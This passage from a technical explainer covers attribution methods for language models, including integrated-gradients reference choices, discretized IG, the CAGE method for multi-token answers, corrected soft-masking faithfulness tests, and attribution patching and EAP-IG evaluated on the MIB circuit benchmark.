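| Reference | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Zero embedding | It usually matches no token, so the model has never received it |
| Padding token | Models normally ignore padding, so they may not have learned a sensible response to it |
| Mask token | Only models trained with masks, such as RoBERTa, know what it means |
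| Average embedding | It has a typical value in every entry but matches no word |
| End-of-text token | The model knows it, but as a sign that the text is over |

*GRAINS* uses a zero or mask embedding, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses an end-of-text embedding.

For methods that replace words, Miglani, Yang and colleagues recommend an alternative that fits the context, such as another city in place of "Palm Coast", and warn that padding tokens can produce unnatural text. Their software can also draw replacements from a distribution, such as common first names, much as expected gradients draws references. The same idea works for IG, but the attributions then measure the effect of naming this city rather than another, not the effect of mentioning a city at all.

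### Paths between words

Even if the reference is a real word, the straight path from it to the input passes through vectors that match no word. A vocabulary contains perhaps 100,000 embeddings, scattered through a space with thousands of dimensions, so the line between two of them will almost never meet a third. Halfway along the path, every token in the prompt is a blend of two embeddings, and the model's gradients there may be a poor guide to how it handles real text.

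A variant called discretized integrated gradients chooses intermediate points near the embeddings of real words. A path to "excellent" might pass close to "fine" and "good", for example. If the points are z_0, z_1, ..., z_m, the attribution for entry i is approximately

Σ_k ∂f/∂x_i(z_k) · (z_k,i − z_{k−1},i)

The method shifts the points slightly so that each entry moves only towards its final value. This avoids the negative credit that a path can create by doubling back, but it also moves the points away from the actual words. Because real words are far apart, the steps are also large, and the sum may approximate the integral poorly. Adding points between the words makes the sum more accurate but reintroduces blends of words.

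### Answers with several tokens

A language model generates one token at a time, so the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Miglani, Yang and colleagues use this sum as the output to explain. Because IG is linear, its attribution for the answer is the sum of its attributions for the separate tokens.

Large effects can cancel in that sum. In one of their examples, which uses Shapley values, a model completes a sentence about the interests of a lawyer named Dave who lives in Palm Coast. The city's attribution is 1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These add up to −0.07, so the city would seem to hardly matter.

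Adding up the prompt's attributions also leaves out any influence that passes through earlier parts of the answer. If a model works out an intermediate result and then uses it, the final token may depend mostly on that result and only indirectly on the prompt. To include this indirect influence, Walker and Ewetz's CAGE method attributes every generated token to all the tokens before it, sets negative attributions to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It then multiplies these shares along each path back to the prompt and adds up the products.

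Suppose a model writes an intermediate result and then an answer, with these shares:

| Generated token | From prompt token 1 | From prompt token 2 | From the intermediate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate result | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Prompt token 2 has more direct influence on the answer than prompt token 1 (0.3 versus 0.1), but token 1 has more total influence. When the indirect path is included, token 1 gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and token 2 gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

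Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with plain summing on four Llama and Qwen models, working with whole sentences. One test inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences whose share of the attribution is within 50% of an equal share. CAGE improved coverage by 40% on average across five attribution methods, and by up to 134%. Most of the gain came from methods that replace sentences. For IG, coverage rose from 0.551 to 0.635 on the smaller Llama model and from 0.382 to 0.414 on the smaller Qwen model, but fell slightly on the two larger models.

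Coverage also assumes that a model relies about equally on every relevant sentence, which may not be true. The deletion tests don't assume this, and on them CAGE beat plain summing in all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 11% to 16% depending on the dataset and models. On multi-step questions with the larger Llama model, CAGE improved IG's deletion score from 0.474 to 0.412 (lower is better). Replacing one sentence at a time and summing the effects scored 0.341 without CAGE, so the choice of attribution method mattered more in this setting than whether CAGE was used.

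CAGE discards negative attributions, so it can't show which parts of a prompt made an answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping them could make the values grow very large or flip sign along the paths.

### When a score rises because more text survives

In 2026, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* identified a problem with soft masking tests for language models. These tests scale attributions to lie between 0 and 1 and use them as probabilities. A sufficiency test keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its attribution and otherwise sets it to zero. The score is high if the model's output stays close to the original. A comprehensiveness test instead removes each token with that probability, and the score is high if the output changes a lot.

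In the sufficiency test, a method whose attributions are larger on average keeps more tokens, which can raise its score even if it ranks the tokens poorly. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random attributions kept 80 tokens on average and scored 0.132. The vanilla gradient, gradient × input and IG kept 18 to 21 tokens and scored between 0.086 and 0.089, so random attributions appeared better than all three methods.

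The correction raises every attribution s_i to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) · Σ_i s_i^α = π

For example, attributions of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 have an average of 0.37. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which raises the average to 0.53 and preserves their order. All methods then keep the same expected number of tokens. The study repeats the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the curve. The table shows averages over five datasets, and higher values are better.

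| Method | Sufficiency, Llama | Sufficiency, Mistral | Comprehensiveness, Llama | Comprehensiveness, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
| Gradient × input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| IG | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |

After the correction, all three gradient methods clearly beat random attributions on sufficiency and perform about equally well. On comprehensiveness, they are no better than random on Mistral. Their lead on Llama comes mostly from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where scores are several times higher than elsewhere. On both sentiment datasets, all three do slightly worse than random.

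Ordinary deletion and insertion tests gave similar results. On Llama, the gradient methods were far better than random at choosing which tokens to restore, but only slightly better at choosing which to delete. Redundant evidence, as in the photograph of two dogs, could explain the difference.

IG may have been at a disadvantage, because the study used only 16 steps and language models often need hundreds. Even with 16 steps, IG took 6.5 seconds per review on Llama, compared with 0.6 seconds for the vanilla gradient and 45 seconds for zeroing the tokens' representations one at a time. The correction doesn't make the altered inputs realistic, since the test still replaces embeddings with zeros.

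### Attribution patching

The same mathematics applies to a model's internal components, such as attention heads, which move information between tokens. Researchers use it to look for circuits, small sets of components and connections that carry out a particular task.

Activation patching measures a component's effect directly. Researchers run the model on two similar prompts, replace one component's activation (its output vector) in the first run with its value from the second, and record how the output changes. In a standard test, the first prompt describes Nick and John visiting a car dealership and ends with "Nick offered a nail to", which the model should complete with "John". The second, counterfactual prompt changes the later "Nick" to "Bob", so neither name is clearly right. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the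 results can depend on how researchers alter the prompt and measure the output.

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). If a component's activation is a in the original run and a′ in the counterfactual run, the estimate is

(a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

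where m is the output and the derivative comes from the original run. This is the first-order Taylor estimate again, with a counterfactual activation in place of a replacement pixel. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies it to connections, by multiplying the change in one component's output by the gradient at the next component's input.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that the estimate fails when the output is flat at the original activation, even if the connection matters. EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient at points between the two runs. One version blends the two prompts' embeddings and computes every activation from the blend. Another blends the activations directly, one layer at a time, which takes more computation.

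Suppose two components have activations a and b, and the output is min(a + b, 3). In the original run, a = 4 and b = 2, so the output has saturated at 3. In the counterfactual run, both are 0. The table compares the estimates with the measured effect of replacing each activation. For EAP-IG, we assume that both activations change steadily along the path.

| Method | Effect of replacing a | Effect of replacing b |
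|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, both change together | −2 | −1 |
| IG, one changes at a time | −1 | 0 |
| Measured effect | −1 | 0 |

Attribution patching misses a because the gradient is zero at the original activations. The slope is 1 along half of EAP-IG's path and 0 along the rest, so EAP-IG multiplies the changes of −4 and −2 by 0.5, giving estimates of −2 and −1. These add up to −3, the effect of replacing both activations together, but neither matches the effect of replacing its activation alone. If only one activation changes along the path, completeness guarantees that IG equals the measured effect. However, this requires a separate path for each component, which eliminates most of the computational savings.

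A counterfactual prompt also provides the reference. Without such a prompt, Apollo Research found no principled reference for internal activations. With the average activation, a natural candidate, the attributions don't add up from one layer to the next, because a layer's average output usually differs from its output when given the previous layer's average. A commenter on the post doubted that completeness was desirable.

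### Comparison with real replacements

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They rank a model's connections, keep the top fraction, and give all the others their values from the counterfactual prompt. The faithfulness of the remaining circuit C is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full model, ∅ is the model with everything replaced, and m is the logit of the right answer minus that of the counterfactual's answer. This is in effect an insertion test on connections instead of input features.

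The benchmark summarises f over many circuit sizes in two ways. Distance is the average gap between f and 1, so the best score is 0, and circuits that behave like the full model score well. Performance is the area under f, so higher is better, and circuits that favour the right answer score well. The table covers the three cases where the team could also measure the effect of replacing each connection. The EAP-IG column gives results for the version that blends embeddings.

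| Task and model | Score | Measured effects | EAP | EAP-IG | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | Distance | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 | Distance | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Distance | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Names, GPT-2 | Performance | 2.30 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 | Performance | 1.21 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 0.28 |
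| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Performance | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.27 |

EAP-IG did best on average, with only five steps. It beat EAP on performance in all 11 combinations of task and model. On distance, EAP-IG won four, EAP won three and four were tied.

Surprisingly, both approximations often beat the measured effects. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is partly because measuring was so slow that they had to use fewer examples. They also point out that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict what happens when many connections change together. In the example above, replacing b alone has no effect, but b matters once a is gone. EAP-IG gives b some credit because it changes everything at once, as the benchmark does. However, attribution patching scores connections separately, as direct measurement does, and it still did well.

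In a follow-up competition, the best performance scores mostly came from combining methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that averaging EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned pruning method scored 2.43 for GPT-2 on the benchmark's private set of name prompts. EAP-IG alone had scored 1.89, and using the measured effects had scored 2.39. Another team noticed that a connection's EAP-IG score can be positive for one prompt and negative for another from the same task. The team dropped the connections with unstable signs and made other changes to the selection, which gave good distance scores in most cases. On multiple-choice questions with Llama, the distance was worse, at 0.45 compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

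A good circuit score doesn't require accurate estimates for individual components. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared estimates with measured effects for the five components that mattered most, and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of measured effects. They also tried a correction that adds the second-order Taylor term, either once or at five points along the path. Their version of IG moves one attention head at a time, so the results don't apply directly to EAP-IG.

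| Task and model | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrections | IG, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Names, Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Names, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too slow |

In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated the effect of one attention head by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th. A correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after a component, not to the component's own nonlinearity. Correcting for the component's curvature made the estimates worse.

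A single correction can also overshoot, as it did on Pythia. It wouldn't help in the example with a and b, because both the slope and the curvature are zero at the original activations. Several smaller steps would help, because some of them reach the part where the slope isn't zero.

Taking more steps may not always remove the error. When only one head changes at a time, IG should approach the measured effect as the number of steps grows. But on the Gemma task, IG and the five-step correction both had errors of about 41%. Two different approximations would be unlikely to have such similar errors if the remaining error came mainly from taking too few steps, so it probably has another source.
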